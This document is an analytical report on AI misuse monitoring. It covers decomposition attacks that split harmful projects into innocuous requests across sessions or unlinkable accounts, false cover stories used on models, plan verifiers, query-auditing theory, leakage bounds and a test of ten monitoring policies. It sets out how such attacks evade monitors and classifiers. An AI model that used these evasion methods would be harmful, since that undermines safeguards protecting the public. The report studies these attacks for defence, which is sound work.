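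Explaining the purpose worked best. The next reply covered 16.4 points more of the checklist than the model's average, compared with 14.9 when the user asked again with the purpose included. Explaining also raised the harm score less than half as much as asking again did. Challenging the model lowered coverage by 7.1 points, and acknowledgements lowered it by 16.1. Zheng and colleagues interpret the drop after acknowledgements as growing caution, but a message like "I see, okay" also gives the model nothing to answer.

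Every simulated user was honest, so the study did not test lying. But the models saw only the text, so a liar who sent the same messages would have received the same kind of replies. The last column therefore also roughly shows what a false explanation can obtain. It overstates the explanation's effect, because longer conversations gave every model more chances to produce something harmful. For example, Qwen3-Next-80B's average worst score on a five-point harm scale rose from 1.5 to 3.3 without clarification and to 3.9 with it.

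Attackers can easily lie about their purpose, and they do. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the attackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms and persuaded Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. Talos found that attackers often needed only to claim that they owned the target system. If forgers and event organisers are equally likely to say "it's for a school play", the likelihood ratio is 1 and the operator can't use the answer to tell them apart.

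An explanation can still be useful if the assistant tailors its help to it. Suppose the assistant asks which event the tickets are for, and the user names a school play. The assistant can then help design a ticket with the school's name on it. A real volunteer gets what they need, but a forger who told the same story gets no help copying another event's tickets. Claude Haiku 4.5's results suggest that a model can do something like this. With clarification, its useful information rose by almost 30 points, while the share of conversations with a harmful reply rose by only 4.3 points.

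A false explanation also commits the user to a story that later requests may contradict, as happened with the supposed network test. The assistant can notice the contradiction only if it still has access to the explanation.

### Checking a plan before it runs

When an AI agent has written its plan for a task but has not started on it, the whole project is visible and no harm has occurred. In *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues tested a check at this point, which they call a Compositional Intent Verifier.

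Given office requests, gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, turned each into a three-step plan. In one request, a user wants board members to see live customer account data on their personal devices. The agent plans to extract the records, reformat them, and publish them to an outside dashboard. Each step is routine, but together they send personal data outside the company without the agreement its policy requires. The verifier, running on the older Mistral-7B, reads the entire plan and must cite the policy clause the plan breaks.

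The verifier classified 10 of 14 such plans as unsafe and the other four as uncertain. It flagged none of the eight benign plans, which involved similar work within permitted limits. The paper also reports that the verifier, combined with rules that track where data goes, detected all 10 "confirmed" attacks. That figure is circular, because a plan counted as a confirmed attack only if the verifier had classified it as unsafe.

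Fourteen plans are too few to estimate the verifier's recall precisely. A result of 10 out of 14 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 42% to 92%. With only eight benign plans, even a false-positive rate of 30% would produce no false flags about one time in 17.

It is also unclear how much reading whole plans helped the verifier. Six kinds of safety classifier largely failed on the separate steps, but Llama 3.1 8B, analysing the plans with step-by-step reasoning, found a violation within a single step in all 14 plans. The classifiers may have failed partly because they check for toxic language or attacks on the model, not breaches of company policy.

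Ahad and colleagues sensibly propose grading the response, with a plan rejected automatically if the verifier puts the probability that it is unsafe above 0.85 and borderline plans sent to a person. Only four of the ten plans that the verifier called unsafe passed that mark, so a company using this rule would have had to review most of the violations by hand. The verifier called two of the other plans unsafe despite giving them probabilities of 0.12 and 0.23.

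Checking a plan against written rules is easier than inferring a purpose. An employee who wants to help the board and one who wants to steal the data would produce the same plan, and the company can stop both without determining their motives. A general-purpose chatbot has fewer rules this specific, and a user who carries out the steps personally never gives the service a plan to check.

### Review by a person

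Human reviewers can use evidence that an automatic monitor lacks. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Such work can lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. Staff became more concerned because the research was due to take place at a military research institute.

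The classifier had already blocked every exchange about the application, so staff didn't need to investigate to stop those answers. But the investigation led them to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic does not offer its models, which shows that a single block can be more useful as a lead than as a refusal.

Review reduces honest users' privacy even if the reviewer clears them, and they will usually never know that it happened. Review also takes time. An operator can restrict a sensitive answer during a review, but each hour of delay burdens honest users, and someone with several projects or accounts can work on another in the meantime.

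### Proof of identity or profession

Proof is stronger evidence than an explanation because it is harder to fake. Suppose that 80% of event organisers could prove their role but only 5% of forgers could produce convincing false proof. Among people who had asked all four ticket questions and passed the check, the odds of forgery would fall from 1:20 to 1:320. Among those who failed, the probability of forgery would rise only to about 19%. Most people who failed would still be honest, so a failed check is a reason to withhold a dangerous capability but a poor reason to close an account.

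Anthropic argues that in highly technical areas of biology, nobody can reliably identify a user's intent from their requests, so a classifier cannot allow all the beneficial work and also block all the harmful work. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, with checks on accounts and institutions and enough stored data to detect misuse. It adds that other AI companies have taken similar steps.

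Such programmes would help many of the biologists and doctors who now face needless refusals. They would do less for students, independent researchers and people at institutions that the company doesn't recognise. They also mainly check whether the person is a real professional, which may not establish what the work is for.

The people in Anthropic's five biology cases were working scientists, and the company says it does not claim they meant harm. Many could presumably have proved their profession. Anthropic also cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive. A scientist in that position could pass an identity check and sincerely give a wrong account of the work's purpose.

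Verification also applies to an account, and the person using that account may change. One criminal operation in the September report got past automated identity checks and took over sessions that its victims had just verified. Trusted accounts become more valuable to steal as they are allowed to do more, so an operator still needs to monitor them.

### Suspending an account

Bans are the most common response in the cases Anthropic describes, but determined offenders often recovered quickly. The operator behind the life-science platform was back within days. In a campaign to copy Claude's abilities, operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba lost a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and promptly moved their traffic to a second pool.

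Banning a user also doesn't remove what they have already obtained. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform that covered about 25 million SIM cards. Banning the consultant's account ended Claude's help with the engineering but didn't affect the platform, which ran on the agency's own equipment with a local model.

The suspected account may belong to a victim. One hacker used stolen access keys for a month in a campaign against European political parties and media, which mixed the hacker's traffic with that of the keys' legitimate owners. An operator that treated an owner as the attacker would suspend a company whose key had been stolen. The operator has to disable the stolen key either way, but it can issue the owner a new one.

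Anthropic banned two researchers studying venoms and toxins without having to establish a harmful purpose, because they had broken its rules on where people may use Claude. A clear breach of this kind is easier to prove than a purpose, which reduces the risk of misjudging someone's motives. But enforcing such rules can also affect many harmless people. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity connected with institutions in states it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

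### Stopping harm and discovering it later

The 2025 espionage campaign shows the difference between preventing harm and discovering it. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The group's software split the attacks into technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, and Claude did 80% to 90% of the work with little human direction.

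Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, it worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. By then, a handful of the intrusions had succeeded. Brown and colleagues say Anthropic discovered the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic is less specific, attributing the detection to the sustained nature of the attack. Afterwards, the company began developing systems to detect such attacks earlier.

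How fast an operator has to act depends on the project. Anthropic's September report describes intruders who went from one stolen credential to control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A review that takes a day would be far too slow to stop them. Other projects lasted for weeks or months, which gave staff more time. One was a Russian procurement manager's effort to get around export controls, which Anthropic says was hard to identify because each request, such as asking a supplier for a price, seemed mundane.

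Misuse that is discovered only after several weeks can still be caught before it does harm. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, but Anthropic removed the account before the sites had built a real audience. In Yemen, a group developing guided weapons divided its work among sessions so that no single session would reveal the purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests, and the group got as far as firing a rocket, apparently without success.

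Some discoveries depended on outsiders. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic that supplied a radio station every day, after a tip from investigators studying the Wagner mercenary group. The investigators knew who ran the station, which Anthropic could not have learned by linking accounts.

These cases can't show how often monitoring succeeds, because Anthropic chose its most notable examples rather than typical misuse and could not include operations it never discovered. Real-time safeguards were less reliable when an Iranian user building tools to spy on people split the work into smaller tasks. Claude refused nine out of ten of the user's openly malicious requests but refused the smaller tasks less consistently.

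An operator acting in real time usually has only part of the evidence, so it should favour reversible actions, such as withholding an answer or pausing an agent. A later investigation can draw on the whole history and justify more severe action. It can also help people the operator cannot protect directly. Once Anthropic told the targeted organisations about the espionage campaign, they could look for intruders themselves. A mistaken warning would have harmed them much less than a mistaken accusation harms a user.

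### Telling the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, killed two family members at home and six people at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI said that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and that staff had considered both banning it and referring it to the police. They decided against a referral because they had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

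TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) reports that the conversations described gun violence and alarmed staff, who debated whether to contact the police. The case did not involve decomposition, and the monitor had worked, but it was hard to decide what the evidence justified.

OpenAI defended its high bar for referring users to police by arguing that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a criticism of the company by the law firm Edelson. Many people write about violence because they are angry, frightened or working on a story, and very few go on to attack anyone. A visit from armed police can also be dangerous, particularly for someone in a mental health crisis.

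But requiring violence to be imminent excludes anyone still months away from acting. The attacker may have had no definite plan in June 2025, and if so, reading the conversations could not have revealed one. Police could have checked things that OpenAI could not, such as whether the person had access to guns or a history of threats. A company's evidence can therefore be worth combining with what the police know, even when it is too weak to show that someone is planning an attack.

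The ban may also have left OpenAI knowing less about the attacker. eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* reports that the attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after police had named the suspect. An operator that bans someone it considers dangerous and tells nobody can no longer monitor that person's activity on the banned account, and it gives nobody else a reason to investigate them.

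OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police, according to the German broadcaster DW. The company told the Canadian government that it would change its thresholds so that a similar case would now lead to a referral, improve its detection of people who return after a ban, and set up direct contact with the police. Lower thresholds will bring more honest users to police attention, but the available accounts include no estimate of how many.

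The harm from a mistaken referral also depends on which authorities receive it. The misuse cases in Anthropic's September report include state security bodies in several countries using Claude to track dissidents, religious leaders and people who file complaints. Reporting a user in one of those countries to the local police could do more harm than the suspected project.

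## Limits on what any monitor can infer

Every response to a suspicion depends on evidence in the requests, but sometimes the requests contain nothing to distinguish a harmful project from honest use. Database researchers studied a version of this problem decades before chatbots existed.

### Questions that are safe one at a time

A statistical database answers questions about groups but keeps data about individuals secret. For example, a company might let its staff ask for the total salary of any group of employees. Someone who asks for the total for a five-person team, and then for four of its members, can subtract the second total from the first to find the fifth person's salary. To prevent this, a program called a query auditor checks whether a new answer, combined with all the earlier ones, would reveal an individual's data.

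Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan (2000), in *Auditing Boolean Attributes*, studied secrets that are either 0 or 1, such as whether someone has a certain illness. Each query asks how many people in a group have a 1. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example with three answers about four people:

$$x + y + w = 1, \qquad y + z = 1, \qquad x + z = 1.$$

No single answer reveals anyone's value, but the last two together imply that $x = y$. This turns the first into $2x + w = 1$, which is possible only if $x = 0$ and $w = 1$. Then $y = 0$ and $z = 1$, so the user knows all four values.

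Kleinberg and colleagues proved that checking for such leaks is coNP-complete, so no algorithm can do it efficiently for every set of queries unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. An auditor can show that a value is still secret by finding two possible databases that fit all the answers but differ in that value. To show that the value has leaked, the auditor has to rule out every such pair, and the number of possible databases doubles with each person added.

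In *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases*, Jonsson and Krokhin (2008) identified which kinds of query avoid this difficulty. They also showed that partial leaks can be harder to detect than complete ones. For some kinds of query, an auditor can efficiently check whether a value has leaked completely, but checking whether the answers have narrowed it down to two possibilities is coNP-complete.

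These results don't apply directly to a capability ledger, because checking whether a ledger contains everything on a list is easy. But a query auditor can determine exactly what each answer reveals, which an AI service can't. It can also treat all the questions as if one person had asked them, whereas a single ledger for a whole AI service would quickly fill up.

Shmatikov's slides also include a theorem about when a secret value cannot be inferred. Suppose one person has a 0, another has a 1, and both appear in exactly the same queries. Swapping their values would change none of the answers, so no calculation from those answers can establish which of them has the 1.

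### Refusals that give something away

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) showed in *Simulatable auditing* that an auditor that has to decide on each query as it arrives can leak information through its refusals.

In one of Shmatikov's examples, a user learns that three secret numbers add up to 15 and then asks for the largest. The auditor refuses only when an answer would reveal someone's number, and it refuses here. If the largest number were more than 5, the user could not tell whose it was, so the auditor would have answered. The refusal therefore reveals that all three numbers are 5.

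Kenthapadi and colleagues' solution is a simulatable auditor, which decides whether to refuse using only the questions so far and the answers it has already given. The user could work out the decision alone, and so learns nothing new about the data from a refusal. However, this auditor has to refuse more often. In the example, it would have to withhold the largest number whatever the three numbers were, because they might all be 5.

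An AI service's refusals can give information away. If a service refuses a question about home printing because of an earlier question, the user learns that it connected the two. If it refuses because of other people's requests, the user might even learn something about what those people asked. A service could avoid this by publishing its refusal rule and applying it only to the user's own requests, but then it could not combine evidence across accounts.

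### The limit for language models

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, first set out the problem of combined answers as a limit on filtering language models. They write a forbidden text as

$$w = S(e_1, \ldots, e_n),$$

where the $e_i$ are permissible pieces and $S$ is the structure that joins them. A filter checks whether each text belongs to a permitted set. Every piece passes, although $w$ would not, and if the user requests the pieces in separate conversations, the filter never receives $S$. Glukhov and colleagues note that Isaac Asimov used a similar idea in fiction, with several robots each performing an innocent-looking step in a poisoning.

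Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to know the structure, so the danger depends on how much the answers add to what the user already has. Without that limit, the argument would make every text dangerous, since any text consists of letters and a useful model has to be able to produce letters. The letters add nothing, because anyone who can put them in the right order already has the text.

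*LLM Censorship* concludes that companies should treat misuse as a security problem and control who has access to what, instead of relying on better filters. It asserts that monitors that combine several sources of information would remain vulnerable, but does not analyse them.

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, by some of the same researchers, measures what the answers add. If $p_0$ is an adversary's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question before using the service, and $p_1$ is their confidence afterwards, the leakage is

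$$p_1 \log \frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

If an adversary's confidence in the answer to a four-option question rises from 25%, a random guess, to 90%, the leakage is about 1.15. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% gives only 0.02, because the adversary still has almost no idea of the answer.

A test of this used biology questions that a guard model had flagged as unsafe. Leakage averaged 0.95 when Mistral-7B, a small model playing the adversary, asked a larger model innocuous sub-questions, compared with 0.43 when it used a well-known jailbreak method. The sub-questions also triggered the filter less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15. On chemistry questions, the difference in leakage was smaller and could have been due to chance.

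A service could guarantee safety by limiting the expected leakage of each answer to some amount $\epsilon$. If the answers are independent in the right sense, $k$ of them leak at most $k\epsilon$. One way to meet the limit is to give the real answer with probability

$$t = \min\left(1, \frac{\epsilon}{L}\right)$$

and a blank otherwise, where $L$ is the largest expected leakage from any single answer. Suppose that $L$ is 1 and the operator will accept a total leakage of 0.5 over ten answers. Then $\epsilon$ is 0.05, and users get a real answer only one time in 20. Honest users lose 95% of the service's value on every subject where the rule applies.

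The researchers also prove a limit for any method that provides such a guarantee. Under this limit, an honest user can still learn a lot if they want something other than the forbidden knowledge, or if the answers make an adversary more confident of something harmless. The trade-off is therefore severe mainly for matched benign requests, where the honest user and the adversary want the same information. The limit also assumes that the service treats everyone alike. If the service could tell a forger from a school-play volunteer, it could answer the volunteer and refuse the forger.

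### Two worlds with the same requests

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, which shares two researchers with TwinGate, examines whether any monitor could make that distinction. It assumes an ideal defender with unlimited computing power and the full history of requests. The defender knows which requests the service can link and exactly what capability each answer provides. The only thing it doesn't know is who will combine the answers outside the service.

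Suppose a harmful project needs the answers to requests A, B and C, and the three requests arrive from accounts with no visible connection.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the service receives | A, B and C from three accounts | A, B and C from three accounts |
| Who gets the answers | One person using all three accounts | Three strangers |
| Result if the service answers everything | The project is complete | Nobody has more than one part |

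Everything the service can observe is identical in the two worlds, including the wording, order and timing of the requests, so the monitor makes the same decision at each step. This is true even of a monitor that decides partly at random, if its random choices are the same in both worlds. The monitor must therefore either allow all three requests and let a harmful project succeed in World 1, or block at least one and refuse an honest stranger in World 2.

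The database swapping argument also applies here, but against the defender. The requests are equally likely whether or not someone is pooling the answers (a likelihood ratio of 1), so by Bayes' rule the probability of pooling stays at its base rate.

The proof also covers anything the service computes from the requests, such as summaries, embeddings, draft answers or a model's internal activations. A more capable monitor might be better at recognising that a question about holograms is useful to forgers, but it could not determine whether the same person also asked about resale sites.

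The proof shows that two such worlds are possible, but it does not establish how often real attackers' requests match honest traffic this closely.

### The price of stopping an attack

An operator that can't tell an attacker's requests from those of honest users can still stop attacks by blocking honest users too. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* calculates the minimum amount of honest use that must be blocked when the attacker tries each request once.

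Suppose each of the attacker's requests is hidden among $c$ matched benign requests for the same capability and is equally likely to be any of the $c + 1$. A monitor that blocks the attacker's request with probability $p$ must then block each of the others with the same probability, which causes $cp$ wrongful blocks on average. To stop a project, the monitor needs to withhold only one of the necessary capabilities, so it should choose the one with the fewest matched benign requests.

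Let $D$ be the sum of these smallest numbers over all the harmful projects, and let $B$ be the average number of matched benign requests that the operator is willing to block. The lowest achievable attack success rate is

$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in the week of the forgery, 40 honest people ask about ticket security features, 600 about resale sites, 900 about listing photos and 2,000 about home printing. Blocking the question about security features affects the fewest honest people, so $D$ is 40. If the operator is willing to block 10 honest people on average, the forger still succeeds at least 75% of the time. To stop the forger with certainty, the operator has to refuse all 40.

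The researchers work through a larger case with 91 harmful tasks that need 365 capabilities between them. If each capability has one matched benign request, the monitor has to block one benign request per task, so $D$ is 91. Full protection means blocking 91 of the 365 benign requests, or 24.93%. Blocking half as many would leave the attacker with a 50% chance of success.

They also collected 11,393 matched benign requests for the same 365 capabilities, between 10 and 53 for each. If the monitor blocks the least requested capability in each task, full protection means blocking 17.54% of the benign requests. If an operator will block no more than 1%, the formula gives a minimum attack success rate of about 94%. An operator could instead focus on the tasks that can be stopped by blocking the fewest benign requests, but stopping even a quarter of the tasks would mean blocking 2.23% of benign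 requests.

These are percentages of matched benign requests, which may be a tiny part of a service's traffic, so full protection might affect few users overall. The formula implies a minimum burden on these requests, but it doesn't show that protection is impossible.

If a necessary step has no matched benign requests, the operator can block it without affecting anyone else. The limit is most severe for projects like the four ticket questions, in which every step is common, and much weaker for projects that need something very few people ask for.

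### A test of ten policies

The test comparing actual monitors with the ideal defender uses the 91 tasks, all synthetic hacking exercises. They come from a set of 491 tasks that commercial models refused to do when asked directly. Even with no monitor in place, splitting worked for only 262, because in the rest some of the answers failed or did not fit together. Of these 262, 91 had enough matched benign requests for every step.

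They allowed each policy to block at most 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. They used most of the 91 tasks to train the monitors and set their thresholds, and kept 21 for the final evaluation. They also tested each policy on 23 tasks of kinds not used in its development. In the table, "Blocked" means the share of matched benign requests that the policy refused.

| Policy | Attacks succeeding, main test | Blocked, main test | Attacks succeeding, new kinds | Blocked, new kinds |
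|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Word-pattern classifier | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate, adapted | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Online clustering, adapted | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Judge with a list of harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Judge reading neutral records | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
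| Ledger with estimated capabilities | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Ledger with exact capabilities | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

All ten policies, including one that applies no defence, either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many honest requests. The best policy within the limits still let 97.6% of attacks succeed in the main test and 99.0% on the new kinds of task.

The four monitors that used a language model as a judge had little chance of doing well. They ran on a Qwen model with only 2 billion parameters and read only the first 400 characters of each request. The matched benign requests opened with a long background passage, so in nearly every case the excerpt the judge read ended before the actual request began. The test is therefore weak evidence about what a strong monitor could achieve.

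The researchers also chose at random which of the matching requests belonged to the attacker. This fairly represents two worlds with identical traffic, but it guarantees that the attacker's wording contains no clues, so the test could not show whether real attackers are equally hard to distinguish.

The exact ledger is more informative, because it was given perfect information about which capability each request would provide. It stopped every attack, but only by combining all users' requests and refusing more than a fifth of the matched benign ones. Some of those refusals occurred because it had to decide before later requests arrived. With hindsight, a defender could have stopped every attack in the same traffic by blocking 17.1% of the matched benign requests.

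The researchers tested a defender that kept a separate ledger for each group of requests the service could link. It blocked no honest users but stopped no attacks, because the attacker used a new identity for each request. A hypothetical defender that knew who was pooling the answers stopped every attack without blocking anyone else.

Repeated attempts weaken protection further because each decision shows the user whether a request got through. A query auditor's refusals similarly reveal something about the data. The service learns less from each decision than the user does, because it doesn't find out whether the person it blocked was a forger or a volunteer.

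### When honest users are recognisable

Protection requires blocking many honest users only if they are as hard to recognise as the attacker. If the benign requests that match an attacker's keep coming from the same identifiable groups, a monitor can let those groups through and block newcomers. For example, if nearly everyone who asks about ticket security features works for one of a few printing firms with long-standing accounts, a question from an unknown account would stand out even if its wording were ordinary.

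In the most favourable case examined, all the benign requests for a capability came from one lasting group. Stopping every attack that had only one attempt then meant blocking about 0.80% of matched benign requests, which amounts to one wrongful block per task, when the honest group first appears. When honest users also arrived through new identities, the share blocked was 17.54%.

Most real traffic probably lies between these extremes. The researchers generated hundreds of random groupings and applied the same rule, with wrongful blocks limited to 1%. The median attack success rate was 80%, but the middle 90% of groupings ranged from 36% to 91%. The result can therefore depend heavily on how honest users are grouped.

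Public datasets don't show which grouping is realistic, but an operator could check its own records. A virologist may ask related questions from the same university account for years, while a school-play volunteer may need tickets only once. This defence is therefore more promising for specialised biology than for ticket printing. It disadvantages newcomers, such as a student starting a research project or a scientist who has just changed jobs.

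### Evidence from outside the requests

The two-worlds argument also holds only if attackers can obtain identities that the service can't connect. Attackers often leave connections between their accounts, and Anthropic has found large networks of related accounts. If the service links all of a forger's accounts, it can read them as a single account's history, which is an easier problem. Proof of identity, payment records and limits on new accounts can make unconnected identities harder or more expensive to obtain.

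A monitor could not tell the forger from the volunteer by identity alone, because both might ask the same four questions under their real names. Authorisation adds evidence about what someone should be doing. If a laboratory had permission to use a model for one approved project, for example, a request for an unrelated capability would stand out. Glukhov and colleagues similarly suggest giving trusted users more freedom than untrusted ones when an AI system is connected to software tools and private data.

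A service can also control how people use its answers. If an agent assembles and runs a program within the company's own systems, a monitor can check the finished program, or the company can prevent it from reaching outside systems. This works for tasks that people are willing to do inside the service, but the company can't control what someone does with a printed explanation of ticket holograms.

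*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* notes that its proof does not cover measures like these, because they add information or restrict what users can combine. Attackers can still try to get around them.

### Other companies and open-weight models

Even a company that linked all of its own accounts perfectly would have records of only its own traffic. If the forger gets three of the four answers from other companies, this company has a record of only one. Liao and colleagues list identities spread across providers as one of the gaps their retrieval system would leave.

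Open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, let users do more of the work where a monitor cannot see it. In both Liao and colleagues' experiments and the test of ten policies, a local model with its refusals removed planned the requests and combined the answers. The service received only the requests that the local model needed help with. As local models improve, they will need less help, so a monitor will have fewer requests from which to infer a purpose.

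Outside sources also change which requests are worth refusing. In the ticket example, the protection that affected the fewest people was to refuse the 40 asking about security features. If the forger can get that answer elsewhere, refusing those people prevents nothing. The next smallest option is to refuse the 600 people asking about resale sites, which is 15 times as many.

Companies could compare their records, which would further reduce users' privacy, but none of them would have a record of requests to a model running on the user's own computer. A monitor is therefore most useful at a service that supplies something hard to get elsewhere, such as help from the most capable models.

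### Stronger models and combined answers

Liao and colleagues study how the danger of combined answers changes as models improve. They compare a deployed model with a reference, the pattern of answers implicit in its training data. A model with unlimited data and capacity would learn this pattern perfectly. The excess loss $\Delta$ measures how much worse the deployed model predicts those answers than the reference does.

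Let $R$ be the probability that combining $k$ answers from the deployed model produces something forbidden, and let $R^*$ be the same probability for answers from the reference. If $\Delta$ is the average excess loss for each of the $k$ questions, then

$$|R - R^*| \le \sqrt{\frac{k\Delta}{2}}.$$

The excess losses over $k$ independent answers add up to $k\Delta$. Pinsker's inequality converts this total into a limit on how much the probability of any event can differ between the two sets of answers. Combining the answers cannot increase that difference.

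With five answers and an excess loss of 0.02 per answer, the deployed risk differs from the reference risk by at most about 22 percentage points. Cutting the excess loss to a quarter, or 0.005 per answer, halves that limit to about 11 points. If the reference risk were 40%, the deployed risk would then be between about 29% and 51%.

The bound allows a stronger model to be either safer or more dangerous, depending on the training data. If the data don't support a harmful result, the reference risk is low, and a model's risk approaches that low level as the model gets closer to the reference. If the data do contain the scattered parts of a harmful project, a weak model may be safe only because it answers badly, and improving it can remove that protection. Safety training complicates this because it deliberately moves a model away from the reference by teaching it to refuse.

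The bound may also be too loose to constrain real models. $\Delta$ is the total excess loss over all the tokens in an answer. With five answers, the limit reaches 100 percentage points once $\Delta$ is 0.4, so it rules out nothing. For a 500-token answer, that is an average excess loss of 0.0008 per token, and real models are probably further from the reference than this.

Liao and colleagues looked for the predicted effect in two experiments. In the first, they broke 100 instructions from the how-to website WikiHow into separate facts and trained small models on text that contained the facts but not the instructions. Wider models assigned a higher probability to the missing instructions. That could reflect better language modelling, so the researchers compared the results with another 100 instructions and found that the wider models' advantage was larger on the first set. But they had also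 added the facts behind the second set to the training text, so the scattered facts can't explain the difference. It may come from the instructions themselves.

The other experiment used the 600 harmful aims that Liao and colleagues had split into five questions each. The same local model combined every set of answers, so only the model answering the questions changed. Four language models then judged which of two combined results would be more useful for the harmful aim. Within both the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models' answers could be combined into more useful results than smaller models' answers. This is more direct evidence that better answers make a harmful project that a monitor misses more dangerous, even when the requests are identical. No human experts checked the judgements, and some pairs of judges often disagreed.

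Size was a poorer guide across families. DeepSeek-Chat's answers were less useful for the harmful aims than those of other models, possibly because it refused 11% of the questions outright, the highest rate among the eight models. GPT-5.2 refused only 2% outright, and its answers were relatively useful for those aims despite its many partial refusals.
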